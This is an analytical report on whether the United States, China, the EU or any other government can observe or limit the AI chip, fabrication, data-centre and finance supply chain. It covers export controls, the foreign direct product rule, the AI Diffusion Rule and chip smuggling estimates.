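# Whether any government can observe or constrain the full AI hardware and capital stack

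## The AI hardware and capital stack and who holds each layer

The AI hardware and capital stack is the chain of companies, factories, buildings and money that supplies artificial intelligence with computing power, or compute. Developers use compute first to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model predicts its data well, and then to run it for users. Both require AI accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, often with tens of thousands in one building. The stack has four layers: chip design; fabrication, including the machines, memory and packaging it requires; deployment in data centres; and finance.

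No country contains the whole AI hardware supply chain. American companies design most of the chips, and a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them with Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and American equipment and parts. Most of the finished chips go to data centres in the United States. Governments take an interest because compute limits who can build the most capable AI systems, and because chips, unlike software, are physical objects that must be made, shipped and installed. Analysts disagree about whether any one government, above all the United States, China or the European Union, can observe or limit this chain. Some think the United States already has the means to limit it, others that no single government does, and others that only an agreement between governments could work.

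### From design to customer

Nvidia's B300, an accelerator produced in quantity from 2025, is a representative AI chip. Nvidia, a Californian company with no factories, designs its chips in electronic design automation software, which simulates and checks a chip before it is made. Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and the British firm Arm together hold more than 60% of the market for this software and 70% of the market for the ready-made circuit blocks that designers buy, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. A new design takes thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia can pay for that out of sales, since it has over 80% of the market for the graphics processors (GPUs) used in AI and a gross margin above 70%, according to the OECD.

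The design then goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose plants print it onto silicon discs called wafers. TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators came from its technology. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. Nikon and Canon of Japan also sell lithography machines, but none that use EUV. Plants of this class are very expensive, and the OECD mentions a $32 billion investment by Intel behind one start of advanced production in the United States.

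*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Other uses included phones, personal computers and networking chips. A government that shut off a leading foundry to stop AI would therefore also disrupt the production of many phones.

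Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply them, and SK Hynix held over half of the market in 2025. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of this memory, about twice as much as Nvidia's older H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up roughly two-thirds of what the four American designers spent on chip components, and Epoch AI cites reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines for them. Much of the memory goes to Taiwan. Korean chip exports to Taiwan rose from $12.8 billion in 2022 to $36.8 billion in 2025, according to Bank of Korea figures reported by Kim in *Taiwan’s share of Korean chip exports more than doubles*.

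TSMC also connects memory to the processor. Its packaging method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The four American designers take about 80–85% of CoWoS capacity. This capacity was the tightest constraint in the supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025, until memory supply became tighter.

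Firms such as Taiwan's Foxconn mount packaged chips in servers, in Taiwan and increasingly in Mexico. Taiwan supplied 36% of American server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, according to the Mexican bank Banamex (Mexico News Daily, *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*). China's share of American purchases of computer equipment had fallen from 60.4% in 2017 to 2%. But China still supplies over 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026).

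The server usually ends up in a data centre owned by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run such sites at the largest scale, or by a neocloud, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Another company often uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI runs most of its models on chips owned by Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google. Outside investors may also own part of a data centre through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds and borrows against one project. A site that a technology company owns outright may serve as security for its loans.

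### Observing and constraining

A government can observe this chain if it knows, from sources it can check, how many chips exist, where they are, who controls them and what they are doing. It can constrain the chain if it can stop, cap or attach conditions to an activity, including one abroad. A government may have either power without the other.

American law requires a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China, wherever the seller is. In 2024 and 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads the difference as a sign of smuggling. It is not proof, since two countries' trade statistics often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. If this reading is right,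 American officials had no customs post at either end of a trade their law prohibited, and the Chinese officials who saw the servers arrive had no wish to turn them back.

### Powers and layers

The location of a company's headquarters and the location of its work each tie its activity to a government. Liu and Turobov (2026) separate these ties in *AI supply chain country report*, which maps the chain in finer detail, with 14 layers and 137 positions. Swiss companies have links to nine of those positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through work on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither tie is enough to establish government control.

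TSMC, for example, is Taiwanese on both counts, but having its factories on the island did not by itself allow prosecutors to treat the diversion of AI servers to China as a crime. *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* (James, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government in Taipei was still considering rules that would allow such prosecutions. The change would have brought Taiwan's rules closer to American ones, according to *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs* (Chen, 2026).

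Finance is the layer where national shares are hardest to estimate. The Stanford AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, but Yeh (2026) points out in *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience* that the Chinese figure excludes state money. The gap in capital spending is proportionally smaller. Heffernan (2026), in an investor's blog post titled *United States vs China*, reports that Goldman Sachs projected 2026 capital spending of $764 billion for the five largest American hyperscalers and $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Both totals include spending on things other than AI.

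The table groups the main firms by where they are headquartered. American export law applies to more than the firms in the American row, because it also covers many goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

| Government | Design | Fabrication, tools, memory, packaging | Deployment | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia (over 80% of AI GPUs, 2025), AMD, Google, Amazon; Cadence and Synopsys (software) | Micron (HBM), Intel (foundry), Applied Materials and Lam Research (tools) | 72% of compute by location (2022 to June 2026); Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world total (end of 2025) | $285.9bn private AI investment (2025); $764bn hyperscaler capital spending (2026 projection) |
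| China | Huawei (28% of the Chinese market, 2025; under 4% of Nvidia's output of compute, 2026), Alibaba, Baidu | SMIC (foundry), CXMT (memory), JCET and Tongfu (packaging); some 90% of the rare earths for chips (2026) | About 10% by location (2022 to June 2026); Chinese companies own just over 5% (end of 2025) | $12.4bn private AI investment, without state funds (2025); $102bn capital spending by four firms (2026 projection) |
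| EU and members | Siemens of Germany (software); no leading accelerator designer | ASML of the Netherlands (sole maker of EUV machines, 2025), Zeiss of Germany (optics) | Nebius of the Netherlands, Mistral of France; part of the 18% or so outside the United States and China | ASML's stake in Mistral (2025) |
| Taiwan | MediaTek | TSMC (90% of the most advanced chips and 99% of AI accelerators, 2024), ASE (packaging) | Foxconn (servers); 36% of US server imports come from Taiwan (first half of 2026) | TSMC, from its own earnings |
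| South Korea | Rebellions, FuriosaAI (both small) | SK Hynix (over 50% of HBM, 2025), Samsung (HBM; second-largest foundry) | Naver, SK; part of the same 18% | SK Hynix and Samsung, with offers of money from customers (2026) |
| Japan | SoftBank, as main owner of Arm | Tokyo Electron (tools), Nikon and Canon (lithography without EUV) | SoftBank; part of the same 18% | SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI |
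| Gulf states | None of note | None at the leading edge | G42 of the Emirates, Humain of Saudi Arabia; part of the same 18% | State funds: MGX of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund |

The United States is weakest in fabrication, the layer that produces the chips for its own data centres. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are strong in fabrication but in little else. China has a firm in every layer, but its best accelerators are little used outside China. The Gulf states are important as buyers and investors but make none of the parts.

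### Two units for counting chips

Adding up chips of different strengths requires a common unit. American export law uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100, the 2022 Nvidia accelerator that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same and a seller can't lower it by quoting the slower speed.

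Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100e, and each has a TPP of roughly 36,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, issued a rule on rented chips in November 2026. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the size at which a foreign data centre's Chinese customers trigger a licence requirement at about 760 H100s, or some 12 million TPP.

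Both units measure arithmetic and leave out memory and the links between chips. This omission matters more as developers spend more compute on running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long series of steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A cap written in TPP alone would have missed much of that growth. The rated speed of Huawei's chips, by contrast, may overstate what they do in practice.

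### Where the compute is and who owns it

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made in China. The estimate starts from customs records. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, that this is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a chip used elsewhere must be exported from Taiwan and imported at its destination. For chips that cross no border, such as Huawei's, Epoch AI adds data on domestic production.

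The American share of each year's new compute rose from roughly 60–63% between 2022 and 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received about 18% of the chips by number over the whole period, but its share of computing power is much lower because its chips are weaker on average.

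Customs records show a country but seldom an address. Epoch AI locates data centers using satellite images and permits. By September 2026, its public catalogue, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, which leaves more than half at unlisted sites. Intelligence agencies may know much more, but Federal Reserve staff (2026) also used Epoch AI's data to chart the world's AI clusters, and they treated the Chinese totals as lower bounds because so little information comes out of China.

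The ownership estimate starts instead from company accounts. Epoch AI works out how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have supplied, largely from the sellers' reported revenue. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with varying values and publishes the middle result. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

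The similarity between 72% and 71% is a coincidence, and neither figure is a check on the other. The location figure covers all chips in the United States up to June 2026, whoever owns them. The ownership figure covers five companies' chips anywhere in the world up to December 2025, and American hyperscalers build many data centres abroad. It also leaves out American owners below the top five.

The two methods put China's share at about 10% and just over 5%, and smuggling probably explains part of the gap. The ownership estimate omits smuggled chips because the seller's accounts show no buyer in China. The Malaysian case suggests that Chinese customs may record some of these chips on arrival. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. Adding that 3% to the ownership estimate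 would bring China's share to about 8%.

Neither estimate covers who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the location data on large clusters, warns that a machine's location need not settle who uses it, since customers can reach many of these systems through the cloud. The ownership data have the same limit, because Epoch AI assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had the use of less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, with the rest going to cloud customers, advertising systems and other work. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's own supply in November 2026. If an American company owns a GPU in Malaysia and rents it to a firm in Shenzhen, the chip counts as Malaysian by location and American by ownership, and it appears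 in neither Chinese total. Malaysia could inspect the building and Washington could question the owner, but only the owner's records would identify the firm in Shenzhen.

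## The case that the United States can limit the whole system

Some analysts think the United States can limit the whole system, even though American officials have no inspectors in Taiwan's chip factories and may not know who rents a chip in Malaysia. They argue that nobody can train or run advanced AI at scale without chips that depend on American technology, and that American law applies to that technology abroad.

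### Four properties of compute

The argument starts from the fact that chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI development, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

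Compute is detectable at the deployment layer because large clusters of chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs permits and a power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023, which is few enough for a government to watch. They also warn that an owner could hide chips underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there. Epoch AI's public catalogue still covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so detection has been harder, at least for outsiders, than this argument implies.

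Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. A seller can refuse to ship it, and a cloud company can disconnect a customer. A chip busy with one customer's work also can't do another's, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm at once. Excludability gives power first to the chip's owner, and a government shares that power only if the owner obeys it.

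Officials can quantify AI hardware by adding up chips in a unit such as total processing performance (TPP), but nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. Without such a measure, a government could not write a threshold into law.

Supply chain concentration comes from chip design and fabrication. A buyer who loses access to TSMC or ASML can't replace them quickly, since EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues think concentration also strengthens the other three properties, because a government that wants to count chips or stop sales has only a few companies to deal with.

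None of the four properties concerns finance. Sastry and colleagues argue that society could monitor and restrict compute if it chose to, and they count companies and international coalitions among the possible policymakers. They don't say that one government acting alone could use these properties.

Other writers argue that the United States can limit the whole system. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, and is behind only in computing hardware, where American export controls keep it behind. Feith (2026), a fellow of the Hudson Institute, calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee. Both rely on the unusual reach of American export law.

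### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes a B300 in Taiwan and the buyer is the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. American law still applies, in five steps, even if the chip never enters the United States.

1. The chip is a controlled item. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to keep a list of sensitive goods and to require licences for them, as the audit office of Congress explains in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Advanced AI chips appear on the list under the code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

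2. American technology helped to make it. TSMC's production lines include American machines, and chip designers work with American software.

3. The foreign direct product rule turns that technology into jurisdiction. The rule places a listed chip under American export law if the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also does so if the factory, or a major component of the factory, is itself such a product. One American machine can therefore be enough, and so can a machine that another country built from American technology. The wording, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), covers chips bound for any location in the world.

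4. The sale may need a licence. This depends on the destination and on the buyer's ultimate parent company. Licence requirements apply to about 40 countries, to five more that BIS added in November 2026, and to companies with a parent in China or another restricted country wherever they operate, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence on account of its parent. BIS can refuse it or attach conditions. A licensing rule that BIS issued in January 2026 required some applicants to have an independent laboratory test every shipment and to list remote users in China and several other countries.

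5. A violation brings a penalty. The possibilities include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Losing those privileges could be worse than a fine for a chipmaker that needs American machines, parts and repairs.

The same logic can apply to chips that no American company designed. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating American export controls. The third step is probably the reason for the warning, since Huawei's chips also come from factories that use American technology.

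BIS has used the method beyond finished processors. In December 2024 it added two more foreign direct product rules and a control on high-bandwidth memory (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The United States is weak in fabrication within its own factories, but its position is much stronger if one includes the foreign factories that can't run without its technology.

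The fourth step has already failed once. The license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China dates from November 2023. In January 2025 BIS moved part of it to another section of the regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger measure that the Trump administration then declined to enforce. Companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). By then, according to Feith, Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore had apparently been buying servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months. Supporters of export controls can fairly reply that Washington had the power all along, but careless drafting made it ineffective.

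### The Entity List

Country-wide rules are too broad for some purposes, so BIS also keeps an Entity List of specific companies, research institutes and other organisations. Suppliers need a licence to send them goods covered by American export law, and foreign direct product rules can extend this requirement to goods made abroad.

Huawei is the best-known case. TSMC made Huawei's early Ascend 910A processor until 2020, when the first Trump administration barred Huawei from having chips made there. This is some of the strongest evidence for the American position, because a decision in Washington ended a Taiwanese company's work for a Chinese customer.

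Despite the ban, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the bare processors that go into finished chips, in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which gave foundries and packaging companies new checks to carry out. The rule presumes that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless the designer or manufacturer shows otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways of showing this in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington thus relies on TSMC for much of the observing. This is practical because TSMC sees every design it makes, but it depends on how well TSMC knows its customers.

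A listed company can also get around a list of names by buying through a subsidiary. BIS tried to prevent this in 2025 with an Affiliates Rule that automatically covered companies at least 50% owned by a listed one. BIS (2025) then suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended. Feith says the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

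Most export controls govern whether a particular sale may go ahead. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, also addressed how much compute each country should have. It was the closest Washington came to a worldwide ledger of compute. The administration wanted to keep the technology from moving offshore and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", in the words of the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

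The rule required a licence for exports of the most advanced chips to every country and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, formed the most favoured group. Buyers based there could get chips through a licence exception or with a presumption of approval, and their countries had no national cap. The least favoured group comprised China, other countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau, and BIS would presume refusal of licences for exports to them.

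Every other country received a default allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s, or about 1% of what Google held at the end of 2025. BIS would normally approve licences up to the allocation and refuse them beyond it. A government could double its allocation by giving Washington security assurances.

Large cloud companies could instead apply to become validated end users, which meant that BIS approved the company in advance rather than each order. A company based in an allied country could seek universal status and build in many countries. Companies based elsewhere, except those from the restricted group, could seek national status for one country at a time. In return, they accepted limits on where their chips went, which Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes as relative shares and absolute caps for each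 country. Only the share limits rise as a company grows. A company with universal status also had to tell BIS the address of a new data centre 180 days before shipping chips there.

All this would have given Washington a great deal of information, and BIS set up a public dashboard to compare each country's allocation with the TPP it had licensed. The resulting ledger would still have had large gaps:

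- It started from zero in January 2025 and ignored every chip already abroad.
- It added up licensed chips, so it missed those shipped under an exception for small orders. The exception allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.
- Chips for validated end users counted against the company's allocation and not the country's, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
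- For buyers using the exception for allied countries, sellers had to send BIS the buyer's certification only for totals of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

It would also have recorded shipments that BIS had authorised, which is not the same as knowing where the chips were a year later.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS formally rescinded most of the rule 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, writing that it "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American companies and several partner governments had protested before the rule took effect, but because it was never enforced, no one knows whether other governments would have accepted their allocations.

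BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. If a German-owned company in Germany buys B300s made in Taiwan, American law still covers the chips, but the sale ordinarily needs no licence. BIS therefore has jurisdiction over the sale but receives no licence application from which it could learn about it.

### Denying chips to rivals

There is considerable evidence that Washington can restrict China's supply. McGuire describes two controls that reinforce each other. One stops Chinese chip designers from using foreign factories such as TSMC's, so they must use Chinese ones. The other stops Chinese factories from getting advanced machines, and he thinks they are stuck at 7-nanometre technology, the generation Nvidia used for a chip released in 2020. As a result, he estimates that Huawei produces a few percent as much compute as Nvidia, even on assumptions that favour Huawei.

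In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let China buy the H200, an Nvidia chip. McGuire argued against the sales, estimating that three million H200s in 2026 would have provided more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If he is right, a single American licensing decision could advance or delay China's supply of computing power by two or three years.

McGuire also thinks the controls reduce Chinese investment. American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, and he attributes most of the difference to the shortage of chips in China. If he is right, a government that limits chips also limits capital, even without any power over lenders or investors. This seems plausible, since a company has little reason to build a data centre it can't fill. But the spending figures don't rule out other causes,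 such as the lower revenue of Chinese cloud companies.

Feith agrees that the controls work where they target real bottlenecks, and he points out that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek complain publicly that they lack chips. He is more worried than McGuire about enforcement, and he told the senators that the American advantage is "not self-executing". Independent estimates suggest that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. In June 2026 he urged Congress to pass several bills. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in measures that detect diversion, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to rented chips. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. If they refused, Washington could use its authority over foreign goods that rely on American technology.

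Feith's clearest success, the ban on EUV machines for China, came through coordination with the Dutch government. His answer to the worry that such governments may not always cooperate is the MATCH Act, a threat Washington has yet to carry out. His account of the H200 also complicates McGuire's. By April 2026 China had received none of the H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell, perhaps because Beijing wanted its companies to buy from Huawei. The United States can withhold chips from China but can't decide alone how many American chips China uses.

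### Limiting American firms

Denying chips to China does not limit the whole system, because most of it is in the United States. Export law covers exports, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within them, but not a sale to a data centre in Texas. A company can therefore install as many chips in the United States as it can buy and power, without BIS approval.

Export law applies to what American companies build abroad, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted where they could build. A company that reached its limit in one country could have built the same data centre in the United States, which was part of the rule's purpose. The rule would have changed the location of compute much more than the amount. The November 2026 measure is less strict in one respect, because it exempts American-owned buyers from the licence requirement in the five newly added countries if their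 suppliers report the shipments.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to domestic control. It required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the government, along with large computing clusters and their locations. Sastry and colleagues note that the government had usually learned of advanced models only when companies announced them. But the order did not limit the size of either training runs or clusters, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

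The physical case for control is stronger at home than abroad, because American officials can inspect a building in Texas and American courts can give orders to its owner. Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to use this access, including licences for large amounts of compute and limits on how many chips a company may link together. They don't all endorse these ideas, and all would need legal authority that export law does not provide. Feith does not ask for that authority. He tells the senators that strict export controls are compatible with light regulation of American companies, and he wants those companies to build faster.

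## The case that no single government can

American export law covers a chip made in Taiwan, but the US government has to apply it through a Taiwanese foundry, Dutch and Korean suppliers, and other governments' customs officers. On this view, control of the stack is divided among many states and companies, so no government can control all of it alone.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) provides the best tools for testing this view, although it is mainly about American power and studies bank messaging and the internet, not AI chips. Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs because newcomers join where most others already are. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from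 the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

### What a government needs besides a hub

Farrell and Newman argue that a government with a hub on its territory gains either power only if it also has laws and agencies able to use the hub. SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions, has its headquarters near Brussels and by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Yet the EU has controlled SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, with prodding from the United States. The EU's financial regulation is fragmented, and it has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. The United States had that office, but SWIFT was not headquartered there. The United States and its allies could use both powers, but only as long as they agreed.

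Much of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies and cables, which let American intelligence agencies collect a great deal of it, even over allies' objections. But Washington had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off.

Farrell and Newman conclude from these cases that states may need to coordinate when the hubs lie in several jurisdictions. The hubs for AI hardware are spread across jurisdictions in this way.

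A bank needs SWIFT for every payment, but a data centre needs Nvidia only when it buys chips. A government that watches Nvidia's sales therefore sees each chip only when it is sold, and blocking the next order does not switch off the chips already delivered. Rented computing is more like SWIFT, because the cloud company serves its customer continuously and can stop at any time.

### The two effects in each layer

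| Layer | Main hubs | Who could observe through them | Who could cut others off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia; Cadence and Synopsys | The United States, most easily where a sale needs a licence | The United States, for exports |
| Fabrication | TSMC, ASML, SK Hynix, Samsung | Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, each for its own companies; the United States through checks it requires of foundries | The same three governments, each for its own input; the United States through the foreign direct product rule |
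| Deployment | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | The United States through company records; host governments through inspection | The United States for exports and some rentals; host governments through permits and electricity |
| Finance | No single hub | Each government for its own lenders and listed companies | Each government for its own investors |

The United States comes closest to both observing and constraining the stack in chip design, since BIS can block Nvidia's exports and learns about them from licence applications. But export law doesn't let it do either for Nvidia's domestic sales.

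No government can both observe and constrain the whole of fabrication. Taiwan could in principle examine every order at TSMC, but it has no authority over ASML or SK Hynix. Its unfinished debate over criminal penalties for diverting AI servers suggests that it may also lack the necessary laws. Like the EU with SWIFT, Taiwan has an important hub on its territory but weak legal means of using it.

Finance may have no hub. Farrell and Newman mention oil as a market with too many buyers and sellers for any single point of control. Money for data centres comes from company earnings, banks, investment funds and states, so it may be more like oil than bank messages, although much of it moves in dollars.

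### Inputs under several governments

Other governments have jurisdiction over the B300's foreign inputs. Washington can't order the Dutch government to refuse a licence or South Korea to expand memory production. It has to persuade them, as it did with the Dutch over EUV sales to China, or threaten them, as it would under the MATCH Act.

Threats can work, but they give allies a reason to reduce their exposure. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientist Daniel Drezner's argument that the United States would most plausibly lose its central position if its allies came to think it was abusing that position. They add that the Western European allies are the states most likely to control important hubs or be able to build alternatives. Both arguments concern finance, where building an alternative payment system mostly requires software and agreement. Nobody can replace EUV lithography that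 way, so an unhappy ally might find it easier to withhold its own input than to do without American inputs.

Even a government that held all four layers would depend on others for inputs outside them. Brookings (2026) finds concentrated choke points in minerals, energy, networks, data and talent as well as in computing hardware. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer and spreads them over more suppliers and partners. This makes the country harder to cut off but gives it little power to limit anyone else.

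The argument from divided inputs is strongest against the idea that Washington can act without cooperation. But Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence, so it is poorly placed to refuse.

### China's separate stack

In 2018, the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. According to Farrell and Newman, the ban appears to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. China had already set goals for domestic production in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, but the ban gave it a concrete example of the danger of relying on foreign suppliers.

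Chinese officials call technologies that foreigners can withhold "stranglehold" technologies, roughly what Farrell and Newman mean by chokepoints. The official aim is an "independent and controllable" supply. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China should master advanced chips and basic software and build AI hardware and software that meet this aim. That October, the party's Central Committee called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other core technologies during the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

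A separate stack would weaken the American government's power both to observe and to constrain. Farrell and Newman expect states less integrated into the world economy to be less exposed to information gathering. They expect those states' exposure to chokepoints to depend on how self-sufficient they have become. A Huawei chip that goes from a factory in Shanghai to a data centre in Inner Mongolia crosses no border and appears in no American company's accounts. BIS may claim jurisdiction over the chip but can't seize it or inspect the factory.

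Official statements are good evidence of what Beijing wants but poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. For now, therefore, the separate stack is a bigger problem for observing than for constraining. It could make constraining harder in future, and each new American restriction strengthens the case for building it. Vladimir Putin made a similar point about financial sanctions in 2014, saying the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

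Self-reliance also gives Beijing a say over American chips, and may explain why the H200s Washington approved had not arrived by April 2026. A seller loses much of its power to attach conditions to a product when the buyer's government is willing to go without it.

### Records in private hands

Companies hold most of the information about the stack. Nvidia knows its direct customers, TSMC knows whose designs it manufactures, Amazon knows who rents its servers, and a lender knows which chips secure a loan. None of them needs to know what the others know, and a server may change hands several times after Nvidia's last record of it.

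Outside a crisis, the EU's existing system for monitoring chip supplies relies heavily on information that companies volunteer, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*. In autumn 2025, Chinese export controls interrupted deliveries to Europe from the chipmaker Nexperia. The disruption showed that the EU had no effective way to monitor such flows, according to Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*, a French trade-press report.

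Private records do not by themselves put a government at a disadvantage, because the government may be able to use them. In the panopticon effect, a state taps the records of private networks, and Farrell and Newman argue that it may learn far more this way than by its own direct surveillance. But the government needs legal authority to demand the records, staff who can combine them, and jurisdiction over the companies that keep them. Washington could obtain a great deal from Nvidia and Amazon if Congress gave an agency that job. It would have much more trouble with a Chinese reseller, whose records might be the only ones that show where a smuggled server went.

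### Three meanings of compute sovereignty

Governments that worry about this dependence speak of "compute sovereignty", usually without defining it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide it into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, what nationality the companies that own the data centres are, and what nationality the companies that supply the accelerators are.

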